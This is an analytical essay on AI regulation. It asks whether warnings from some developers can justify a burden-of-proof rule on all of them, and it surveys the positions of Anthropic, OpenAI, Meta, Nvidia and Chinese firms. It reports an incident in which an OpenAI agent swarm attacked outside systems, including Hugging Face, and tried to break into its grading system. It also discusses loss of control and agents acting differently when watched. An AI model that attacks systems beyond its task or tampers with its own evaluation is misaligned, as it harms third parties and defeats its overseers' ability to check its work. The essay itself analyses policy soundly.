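# When AI developers disagree about catastrophic risk: can some firms' warnings justify a burden of proof on all of them?

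## The argument from developers' warnings, and where it has a gap

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous it is. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have said publicly that it could lead to a catastrophe, meaning mass death, very large damage, or a lasting loss of human control. Meta's leadership and several Chinese developers reject that warning or the remedies others base on it. Researchers and campaigners have proposed a burden-shifting rule, under which a developer would have to show that its work is acceptably safe before proceeding, instead of a regulator having to show that it is dangerous. They often cite the companies that issued warnings, but the rule would also bind the other companies, and it is not obvious that the warnings can justify that.

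A conceding developer is a firm whose leadership states that its technology, or technology of its kind, could cause a catastrophe. A dissenting developer is a firm whose leadership rejects the warning, its seriousness, or the regulation based on it. These are different disagreements, since a firm that accepts the danger but opposes a particular law is much closer to the conceding developers' position than a firm that thinks the danger is imaginary.

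### Who loses when nobody knows

The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence and to persuade. Whoever bears it loses if the matter stays unsettled, so when there is little evidence, the choice of who bears it can decide the outcome by itself.

New medicines are the familiar case. Under U.S. federal law, nobody may put a new drug on the interstate market until the government has approved an application that includes full reports of the safety tests (U.S. Code, 2020). The health secretary must refuse the application if the tests show that the drug is unsafe, if they "do not show that such drug is safe", or if there is too little information to tell. A maker whose evidence is inconclusive therefore cannot sell the drug. This arrangement took a century of law and rulemaking to develop, according to *The U.S. Drug Approval Process*, a primer for Congress (Randall, 2001).

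The rule for dietary supplements is the reverse. When the government accuses a supplement of being adulterated, another section of the U.S. Code provides that "the United States shall bear the burden of proof on each element". According to testimony to the U.S. Senate, companies may therefore freely market supplements whose ingredients were already on sale before a 1994 statute, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to show that a product presents a significant or unreasonable risk. Supplements containing ephedrine alkaloids, a group of stimulants, stayed legal on those terms until the FDA issued a rule against them in 2004. Even then, a former manufacturer sued to overturn the rule, according to a court opinion on the legal database Justia. Congress treated new ingredients more strictly, in that a supplement can be unlawful because there is too little information about a new ingredient,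 though the government must still prove that the information is inadequate.

So inconclusive evidence keeps a drug off the market but usually does not remove a supplement. The seller's own opinion does not matter in either case. A drug company that is certain its pill is harmless must file the same application as one with private doubts, because Congress imposed the requirement on a class of product.

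### Affirmative safety

Advocates of a burden-shifting rule want to treat advanced AI more like the drug. Akash (2023) argued in an April forum post, *Reframing the burden of proof*, that companies should have to prove their models safe, rather than auditors having to prove them dangerous. *Affirmative safety*, by Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), developed the idea into a regulatory proposal. A regulator would list categories of risk, such as AI-enabled biological weapons or a widespread loss of control, and set a limit for each. A developer would have to present evidence that its activities keep each risk below the limit. The standard allows some risk. Wasil and colleagues cite the example of nuclear power, where a reactor's designer must show that the expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years.

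They describe several kinds of evidence that a developer might bring:

- Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs, for instance under attack by testers who try to make it misbehave.
- Cognitive evidence comes from its internal workings. A developer might show that its tools can tell an honest model from a deceptive one when the two produce identical outputs.
- Developmental evidence comes from the way the developer built the system, including mathematical guarantees about it.
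- Operational evidence concerns the company itself: its information security, its safety culture and its capacity to respond to an emergency.

Much of this evidence does not exist yet. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research into the internals of models had produced nothing that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. Miotti (2023) writes more bluntly in *Taking control*, a set of policy proposals for governments, that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety." If that remains true of the strongest systems, the burden of proof amounts to a prohibition for any developer that carries it. A conceding developer might think the prohibition a fair response to the risk it has described, but a dissenting developer would be prohibited because of a danger it does not believe in.

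Under the proposal, a dissenting developer could still argue that its system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, which is roughly what many sceptics believe about current models. A company would normally meet the burden of proof with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how to write one for advanced AI, lists inability as one of four groups of arguments a developer could use. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, think that this makes safety cases politically workable among people who disagree about the future of AI, since safety is easier to demonstrate when a system's capabilities are limited. A sceptical firm would still have to demonstrate its system's safety to someone else's satisfaction.

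Wasil and colleagues would apply the rule to "entities developing or deploying high-risk AI systems", and they define these systems by what they can do. Their examples include models that substantially lower the barrier to making biological or nuclear weapons and models that enable powerful cyberattacks. Most of the firms concerned are frontier developers, meaning firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, although each law draws that line differently. Many proposals also use a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which a duty or safeguard begins to apply. Bengio and colleagues want requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain "capability milestones". Miotti draws the line by the computing power used in training, which is easier to measure but only a stand-in for ability. None of these definitions depends on a company's opinion of its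 own product.

The proposal fits open-weight models badly. These are models whose trained parameters, or weights, other people can download and run. The health secretary can withdraw approval from a drug that turns out to be dangerous, and a company that keeps its model on its own servers can cut off access, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies on other people's machines. Wasil and colleagues illustrate good information security with Anthropic's promise not to develop certain dangerous systems until thieves would be unlikely to obtain the weights. A company that publishes its weights could hardly offer such evidence. Some dissenting developers release open-weight models, so a duty modelled on a conceding firm's practice could fall most heavily on companies that never conceded anything.

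### The argument in steps

The case for all this starts with people. In their first paragraph Wasil and colleagues report that the chief executives of three companies, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. They go on to quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, for whom the bad case is "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at about 10–25%. The heads of companies are not the only witnesses. Wasil and colleagues also cite Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm. But no other company's view of the danger appears in that opening. Miotti had begun in the same way, with the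 same three chief executives and the same two remarks, before asking that every company above a threshold of computing power show its systems to be safe. (Wasil and colleagues list that work as Miotti's and Wasil's together, so the resemblance is no accident.)

Reduced to its bones, the argument from warnings runs as follows.

1. Some developers say that AI of the kind they build could cause a catastrophe.
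2. Whoever says this of its own product should have to show that the product is acceptably safe before proceeding.
3. Therefore, all developers of such AI should have to show that their products are acceptably safe before proceeding.

The second premise is appealing because a company that tells the public its product might kill them is poorly placed to accuse a regulator of inventing the danger. But suppose firm A says that its models could cause a catastrophe, and firm B says that neither its own models nor A's could. The first premise is true because of A, and the second places a burden on A. Neither premise places a burden on B, but the conclusion does. The argument has the form "some developers concede the risk; every developer that concedes it bears the burden; so every developer bears the burden", which is invalid. At most, the premises support a burden on the firms that concede the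 risk.

Placing a burden only on the firms that concede the risk would also discourage candour, because a company could escape it by saying nothing or by retracting what it had said. That is a good reason not to regulate only those firms, but it does not support the claim that B's product is dangerous. Someone who has not yet accepted a burden on any developer could just as well conclude that A should not bear one either.

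Wasil and colleagues have a better argument than this, and it is probably the one they intend. They observe that in high-risk industries, the developer or manufacturer has to show that its activities keep risks acceptably low. Advanced AI is a high-risk industry, so AI developers should have to show the same. This version is valid, and it covers B. But the gap is now in a premise instead of the inference, because B disputes that advanced AI is a high-risk industry, and the executives' warnings are part of the support for that claim.

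Other advocates rely less on what companies have admitted. Bengio and colleagues place the burden on frontier developers because current tests can easily miss problems and because governments may not acquire the expertise to assess the systems in time. They add that developers have in-depth experience with their own systems. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duties under international law, takes a similar argument from a dissenting opinion by Judge Weeramantry in the *Nuclear Tests* litigation: the party that causes a threat may hold most of the information about it, so it should bear the burden of proof. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also assigns the safety case to developers in general, and recommends that governments build the capacity to check it.

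These reasons apply to B as fully as to A, but they are stronger reasons for deciding who should produce the evidence than for requiring it at all. The makers of spreadsheet software also know more about their product than any government does, but nobody asks them for a safety case, because nobody suspects that spreadsheets could cause mass death. There must first be some reason to suspect danger. Bengio and colleagues base their suspicion on technical research, and do not need a chief executive to confirm it. If an advocate relies on chief executives' statements instead, B can ask what those statements have to do with B.

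### Three senses in which a warning might bind

Advocates could answer that A's warning does bind B. "Bind" could mean at least three things here: that the warning commits B, that it is evidence about B's technology, or that it counts as the industry's consent to the rule. A warning can bind B in one of these senses but not in another.

If the claim is about commitment, it means that A's statement counts against B as if B had made it. An executive can speak for a company, and a trade association may speak for its members on matters they have delegated to it, but in both cases the speaker already had a relationship with the party it bound. Competitors have no such relationship merely because they sell similar things, and courts have their own rules about when one party's admission counts against another. For the claim to hold, B would have to have authorised A to speak, joined A in a statement,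 or signed a document with much the same content. The last is worth checking, because a company may have signed something that goes further than what its leaders now say in public.

In the evidential sense, A's warning only has to provide information about a technology that both firms build, and it need not commit B to anything. Suppose that two drug companies sell pills with the same active ingredient, and one announces that its pill damages the liver. The announcement is evidence about the other company's pill if the ingredient does the damage, whatever that company says, but not if the cause is a contaminant in the first company's factory. Similarly, for A's warning to be evidence about B's models, the danger has to lie in something the two firms share, such as their training methods or the abilities of the resulting systems. A must also be in a position to know, and must be more likely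 to give the warning if the danger is real than if it is not. A company might instead warn of danger to impress investors with how powerful its product is. B's denial is also evidence, but B has motives that could influence what it says too.

The 2023 statement that the three chief executives signed is about AI in general and does not mention any signatory's product. It is therefore an awkward fit for the argument's second premise, which concerns what a firm says about its own product. It fits the evidential sense somewhat better, because a claim about AI in general, if true, applies to B's models as far as they are the kind of AI in question. Tests on the models can help settle whether they are, without asking B's management. Unlike commitment, evidence also comes in degrees, so a warning might justify a modest duty, such as running certain tests and reporting them, without justifying a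 rule that stops B until it has proved its case.

Consent matters politically because legislators hesitate to impose on an industry a burden that the industry calls unworkable. That objection seems to lose its force when the heads of leading firms say that their technology could end in disaster. But for the warnings to give consent on behalf of the industry, the firms that issued them would have to represent it by some measure that B has reason to accept. A large market share is not obviously such a measure, particularly if the rule would cost B more than it costs A. The firms would also have to have consented to this rule, and a firm can acknowledge a danger without accepting a burden of proof. Anthropic, one of the three firms, published a policy in 2023 that tied its safeguards to the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Miotti, a critic of such policies, objected that under them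 a system is presumed safe until an auditor shows otherwise, the reverse of the rule he wanted. If he read Anthropic's policy correctly, the firm had conceded the danger without accepting the burden even for itself. Nor does a legislature strictly need anyone's consent, since governments regulate unwilling industries all the time. Consent can make a law easier to pass, but A's willingness to accept the law has no bearing on whether B's product is harmless.

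## What Western developers say about catastrophe

The 2023 extinction statement committed its signatories to no specific action. By the end of 2026, two of the firms whose chief executives signed it, Anthropic and OpenAI, were proposing limits on their own work. Meta has explained its dissent at greater length than any other Western developer. It now accepts that much of the danger is real but disputes what should follow from it.

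Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, signed it too. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not. A missing signature is weak evidence, because people decline to sign statements for many reasons, but both men have since explained themselves in public.

### What the conceding developers now propose

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. His second was an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging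 Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to break into the system that was grading them.

The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei worried about a more capable swarm with the same faults. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This warning is more useful to outsiders than the 2023 statement because it includes a mechanism and a period, and others can check whether models are acquiring the abilities it describes. He also warned against treating the incident as one company's failure. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if the attack had been its own.

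His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (Infobae, 2026) pointed out that this step lets other people check what Anthropic does but does not slow it down. Slowing down depended on rivals agreeing to do the same, and on an exemption from U.S. antitrust law so that the companies could discuss it.

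Other chief executives responded favourably within days. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman agreed on the need to pace development and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Elon Musk, who leads the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would do little to address either of Amodei's reasons for pacing development,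 because recursive self-improvement goes on inside companies and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a training environment before any public release.

On 30 November both Amodei and Altman went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and this time he announced a delay. Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It was also trying out a 14-day wait before using a new leading model in research meant to make the next one more capable. His outline for legislation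 would let the authorities block a model's training, release or use inside the company.

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day. While Amodei fears agents that pursue aims nobody gave them, Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably has the aims its makers intended, could be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. They therefore want to limit how capable superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities) becomes relative to people. Altman wrote on X that society could relax these limits as safety measures improve and people's own capabilities grow.

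The essay also contains something close to a burden-shifting rule. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. The test for passing the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. OpenAI also gave a commercial reason for wanting shared standards. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", and did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

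Miotti complained in 2023 that Anthropic's policy left the burden of proof with the auditor. That complaint is harder to make about the two November essays, in which firms that concede the danger ask for rules that would bind them. But the firms still decide for themselves whether to proceed, and in January Anthropic will judge whether its own safeguards are good enough to begin pretraining.

How far the concession applies to other firms is less clear. In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that the risk is fixed, and thinks the right choices can make it very small. In the earlier comparison with two makers of the same pill, this puts much of the danger in the factory. A dissenting developer could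 agree and answer that its own factory is clean. But Amodei also believes that the incidents reveal a problem across the industry, which puts some of the danger in the ingredient. His view seems to be that the technology is dangerous by default and that care makes it safe. If so, his warning does cover other firms, but they could still argue that they have taken enough care.

### Doubts that the danger is real or near

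The most basic form of dissent is to deny the danger. Yann LeCun, one of the field's best-known researchers, did so repeatedly while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. In 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI as a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." He thinks large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, will not lead to human-level intelligence. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, so his remarks should not be taken as Meta's present position.

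Zuckerberg set out that position on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He is dismissive at first: he is surprised that so many people who build AI talk in terms of "doom", and he does not understand why anyone who believes that AI will eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. But he also expects both AI's challenges and its opportunities to be greater than any in living memory, and he says that people should take this very seriously. His concerns include cyberattacks, biological weapons and whether humanity keeps control of superintelligence.

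Zuckerberg even describes how control might be lost. In his scenario, an AI system improves itself and finds ways to get 100 times more intelligence out of each gigawatt of computing. Running on a small part of the world's computers, it could then have more intelligence than everyone else combined and become "the singular superintelligence we fear". An outright sceptic would not write this, and on the definitions used here Zuckerberg comes close to being a conceding developer. He dissents on how serious the danger is compared with other dangers, and on the remedies.

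He sounds most sceptical about biological and chemical weapons. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a scale that mattered. Because there are few precedents, he asks for humility about how likely the danger is. He says laboratories should keep working to reduce the risk, and that if harmful examples begin to appear, "then we should adjust our strategy".

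This is a view about the burden of proof, although Zuckerberg does not use the phrase. People get the technology while the evidence is unclear, and it is restricted only once there are signs of harm. That policy is reasonable for harms that start small and grow, and U.S. law treats most dietary supplements in roughly this way. It works poorly for an engineered pandemic, because the first clear sign of harm could be the catastrophe itself. Zuckerberg is right that there are few precedents, but that is no more evidence that the risk is small than that it is large.

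### Concentrated control as the worse danger

Most of Zuckerberg's essay is about power. He argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent towards everyone, because people's values conflict. Safety therefore has to come from a balance of power, he concludes, in which many people and businesses have capable AI agents that check one another. In his example, one person with a superintelligent lawyer could win cases without deserving to, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. Likewise, one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had them, defenders would use them to repair their systems.

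On this view, the most dangerous course is for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them to themselves, even if they cite safety as the reason. Zuckerberg told Axios (*Zuckerberg*) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing. He also plans to publish the weights of some new models. In 2024, however, he said that it might not be safe to open-source a model if AI's capabilities changed significantly (Fortune, 2025).

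The attack on Hugging Face gives this side some evidence too. When the company tried to analyse records of the attack, closed commercial tools treated them as potentially malicious, according to The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres*. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. A rule keeping such models off the internet would have made it harder for the company to understand the attack.

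The fear of concentrated power is a serious objection to a badly designed burden of proof. If only two or three companies could afford to prove their models safe, the rule would give them control of the market and perhaps considerable political power. The technology journalists at Platformer object that Zuckerberg recasts safety as a matter of who has power, when people are worried about whether anyone can control the systems. Concentrated power and uncontrollable systems can both be real dangers. Even if ownership were decentralised among a billion people, agents that nobody can control would still be dangerous.

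His examples also assume that defenders gain as much as attackers from the same tool. This is plausible in a courtroom, where each side gets a lawyer and a judge decides, but less so for a virus, which may spread faster than people can make and distribute a vaccine. Zuckerberg appears to see the difficulty. He wants developers to give the government copies of their models during training, so that officials can secure critical systems early, and he allows that the government may need "some period of advantage" in using the most advanced ones. This head start would be unnecessary if it were enough to give everyone the same capability at the same time.

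His claim about alignment is weaker. He argues that people will not adopt agents they do not trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will by definition have solved the problem of aligning them with individuals' interests. Widespread use would show that people trust their agents, but that trust might be misplaced, particularly if an agent behaves better when its owner is watching.

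Zuckerberg still accepts that delay and coordination are sometimes right. He says that if American labs are more than a few months ahead, taking more time over new risks may lead to safer solutions. He also says the labs should coordinate and adjust if a system that is improving itself gives "any indication of harmful behavior". Amodei would say that such indications have already appeared, so the two disagree partly about how to interpret recent events. Their disagreement is narrower than Zuckerberg's remark about doom suggests.

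### Markets and liability as sufficient safeguards

Zuckerberg answered the calls for a slowdown in a post on X on 15 September, without naming Anthropic. He wrote that developers already have a strong incentive to align their agents, because people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask. Thomas, reporting for Reuters, quotes him as saying that any laboratory that neglects alignment "will fall behind". Zuckerberg added that developers face significant liability if their models cause harm. He concluded that each developer has both the incentive and the ability to go at whatever pace safety requires, without waiting for the others.

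Zuckerberg's example was Meta's own agent, Muse. Meta had postponed its release by several months to make it safe and secure, according to ABC News's *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," Zuckerberg wrote. He also said that Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas and that other laboratories could do the same.

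This is a fair criticism of the September version of Amodei's plan, which depended on other companies for nearly all the slowing. It also shows that a dissenting developer will give up months in a competitive market for what it says are safety reasons. But the case is a favourable one for his argument, because Muse is a consumer product that acts on people's behalf, and a security failure would have hurt Meta's customers and then Meta. A developer has less incentive to prevent harm that falls on strangers. For example, someone who uses an agent to attack a hospital's computers will be satisfied with the product if it does what he asked.

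The delay is also in tension with the August essay, in which Zuckerberg wrote that any policy that slowed American releases, "even by a month", could put American leadership at risk. He could reply that a company, unlike a government, knows when it can wait. That may be true, but a company will naturally choose the delays that benefit it on balance, and the disputed risks fall mostly on everyone else.

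Liability is supposed to close this gap by making the company pay for harm to outsiders. Amodei also wants existing liability to stay in force, even for companies that comply with AI regulation, so the two men differ over whether it is enough. It may be enough for ordinary harms, because large payouts get a board's attention. Meta itself recently agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle lawsuits by U.S. states, which alleged that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children; it did not admit wrongdoing. But the threat of liability deters least where the possible harm is largest, because no company can pay out more than it owns. The botnet Amodei describes would do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Compensation also means little after a catastrophe that kills the people who would have sued.

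Huang makes a similar case with less theory. At a conference in San Francisco on the day of Zuckerberg's post, he said that safety should remain a top priority but that companies could solve the problems themselves, without new laws or an industry-wide slowdown. He called the choice between speed and safety a false one. He said that a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

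Huang's rule depends on the company noticing the fault before other people get hurt. He gave no reason to think a company always would, and that is hard to assume after OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company.

The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026) reports that Huang resigned in November and returned to his post on the 23rd, less than two weeks later. His September remarks are a better guide to what he thinks about AI risk than his private testimony to three House committees on 1 December. The testimony concerned Nvidia's compliance with U.S. rules, and according to the blogger thezvi, Huang mostly said that he did not know or did not recall.

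### The warner's business interest

Critics also suspect the warnings because of who gains from them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company, Anthropic, was ahead of OpenAI. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. A leading company has an obvious reason to favor a rule that keeps its rivals behind it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, did not name Anthropic but said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while they lobby for new regulations.

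Zuckerberg hints at the same suspicion when he describes laboratories that rationalise keeping their best models to themselves as a matter of responsibility and safety. Karpf, who is not a developer, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and he objects to the industry regulating itself, a conclusion no dissenting developer would welcome. If Anthropic's interests make it a bad judge of how fast to go, Meta's must do the same, and the natural remedy is an outside judge.

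The argument gives some reason to discount Amodei's warning. Anthropic went public in mid-November in the biggest initial offering in history, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Its shares rose by more than 10% on the day of the second essay, though they were also recovering from a fall the week before. The essay supported three bills to tighten controls on exports of advanced technology. One of them would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Nvidia and Anthropic therefore each have money at stake in whether legislators believe the other.

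However, some commercial pressure may push Amodei to understate the danger rather than exaggerate it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Amodei has to believe good practice can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify Anthropic competing at the frontier. An executive who wants to impress investors would choose a risk that sounds enormous but manageable, which is more or less the risk Amodei describes. This does not show that he is wrong, but it does mean that his confidence in the remedy deserves at least as much suspicion as his alarm.

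A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its beliefs than its statements are. Anthropic's six-week delay is therefore some evidence that it takes safety seriously. Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Meta delayed Muse for longer, so by the same standard Zuckerberg can claim to take safety seriously too. But both companies are describing their own conduct, and outsiders cannot easily tell how long either would have waited without safety concerns.

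### Where agreement stops

This debate often conflates three claims: that the danger is real, that firms should slow down, and that government should be able to block a model. The table gives each leader's position on each claim as of early December 2026. A dash means the position is unclear from the statements described above.

| Firm and leader | The danger is real | Firms should slow down | Government should be able to block a model |
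|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Amodei) | Yes | Yes, without stopping; has delayed its own next model | Yes, including its training and internal use |
| OpenAI (Altman) | Yes | Yes, with limits on capability relative to people | — (wants developers to demonstrate safeguards at each threshold, as a shared industry standard) |
| Google DeepMind (Hassabis) | Yes | Supported Amodei's September proposal | — |
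| xAI (Musk) | Yes | In public release; thinks research is unlikely to slow | — |
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | Largely, but concentrated power worries him more | Each firm as it sees fit; no coordinated slowdown | No fixed review that would delay releases; early access for government instead |
| Nvidia (Huang) | Treats safety as a priority that companies can manage | Only a firm that finds its own product unsafe | Thinks new laws unnecessary |

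Amodei is the only one of the six who plainly accepts all three. Outlook India notes that he had already argued in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should have the power to intervene in the deployment of risky systems, so he has been fairly consistent on this point.

A person can accept one of these propositions and reject the next without contradiction. Zuckerberg can believe that superintelligence might escape human control and still oppose a coordinated slowdown, because he thinks it would leave power in too few hands, or in China's. Musk can say that Amodei is right and mean something that would not affect the training of new models. An advocate of a burden of proof on training can therefore cite at most two of Amodei, Altman and Musk in support.

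The dissent is also less complete than it looks in the right-hand column. In the August essay, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker on how to deploy superintelligence, and he thought an industry-wide version of the process would help. So he accepts that the person who wants to release a model should have to satisfy somebody else first. How demanding that requirement is depends on who has to be satisfied, and Meta's directors serve a company that Zuckerberg effectively controls through special voting shares.

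## What Chinese developers say about catastrophe

DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, has put a cautious warning about catastrophic risk in writing, although Chinese developers have a reputation for dismissing that risk. On 3 December 2026 the company, which is based in Hangzhou and lets anyone download its models, published a summary of its policy on what it calls systemic risk. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, DeepSeek wrote that more and more research suggests the most advanced general-purpose models may already have shown the potential to cause systemic consequences. DeepSeek's four areas of concern are cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

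DeepSeek uses "loss of control" to mean that people could lose the ability to steer a model reliably, change it or shut it down, as the Yicai journalist 刘 explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). It adds that the danger depends on the model's abilities and inclinations, the resources it can use and the setting in which it runs. A model that could deceive people therefore poses a different risk depending on whether it tends to do so. Amodei similarly claims that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model.

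DeepSeek hedges with "may" and attributes the finding to research in general. But its policy covers systemic risks that its own models might create, so in one respect the policy is more specific than the 2023 extinction statement, which does not mention anyone's products. By this report's definitions, DeepSeek is at least as close to being a conceding developer as Zuckerberg's Meta is.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

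DeepSeek assesses each unreleased model separately in each of the four areas, by comparing it with models that already exist. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three tiers:

- L1 models are less capable in the relevant area than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish their weights once they pass a safety assessment.
- L2 models match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but fall short of the best models that companies keep on their own servers. DeepSeek must analyse whether they come near its "red lines", the limits it has set on risk, and take measures to reduce the danger. An internal ethics committee must also approve the release of the weights.
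- L3 models match or exceed the best models anywhere. DeepSeek may publish their weights only if an assessment shows a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and the company must keep a written record.

Before releasing a model's weights, DeepSeek must also test the model without the safeguards it adds to its website and programming interface, because people who download the weights would not have those safeguards, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

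The rule for the top tier, L3, shifts the burden of proof on a small scale, because DeepSeek keeps a model's weights private if it cannot tell whether the model is safe enough. But DeepSeek also judges whether it has met that burden, through a committee of at least seven members drawn from teams such as management, legal and product. Outside experts join only when DeepSeek thinks it necessary. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests, which is a fair worry about Anthropic and Meta too.

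The tiers also rate a model's danger relative to what other companies have released. If a rival publishes a stronger open-weight model, some of DeepSeek's models will drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. This is partly reasonable, because one more copy of a widely available capability adds little risk. However, a single developer without such a policy could relax the rule for every developer that has one.

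Still, this is a considerable change from a year earlier, when *The problem with DeepSeek*, in the newsletter Transformer, criticized the company for apparently doing no safety testing before it released its V3.2 model.

### Moonshot, Tencent, Alibaba and Z.ai

Other Chinese firms have said less, and mostly about hacking. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and said it aims not to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It had removed hacking-related material from the model's training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%. K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor. Nobody had independently verified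 the results.

Moonshot therefore accepts that some open-weight models would be too dangerous to publish, at least in this area. How much it has promised depends on what it means by the "absolute frontier". If the phrase includes closed models, Moonshot could publish a model as good at hacking as the best one Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, but not a better one. DeepSeek's policy calls for extra scrutiny much sooner, once a model matches the strongest open-weight one.

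Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at Tencent and formerly of OpenAI, gave a broader warning in Hong Kong in November. He said that models' ability in cybersecurity, and soon in biology, would reach "a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent had reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month. A warning of "harm" is much weaker than a warning of mass death, but Yao attributes the danger to the abilities of models in general, so his warning would apply to his competitors' products too.

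Alibaba and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) took steps that could count as precautions. Alibaba presented the latest version of its flagship model, Qwen, without publishing the weights. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before it published the model's weights in August.

It is hard to infer beliefs from this conduct. Alibaba may simply want customers to pay. On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce published a draft that would restrict or ban exports of 40 technologies, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). The draft would cover AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and perhaps the use abroad of models that officials consider world-leading. This would have given even a company with no fear of catastrophe a reason to make its next model worse at hacking. But the draft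 cannot explain Z.ai's precautions, which came two months earlier.

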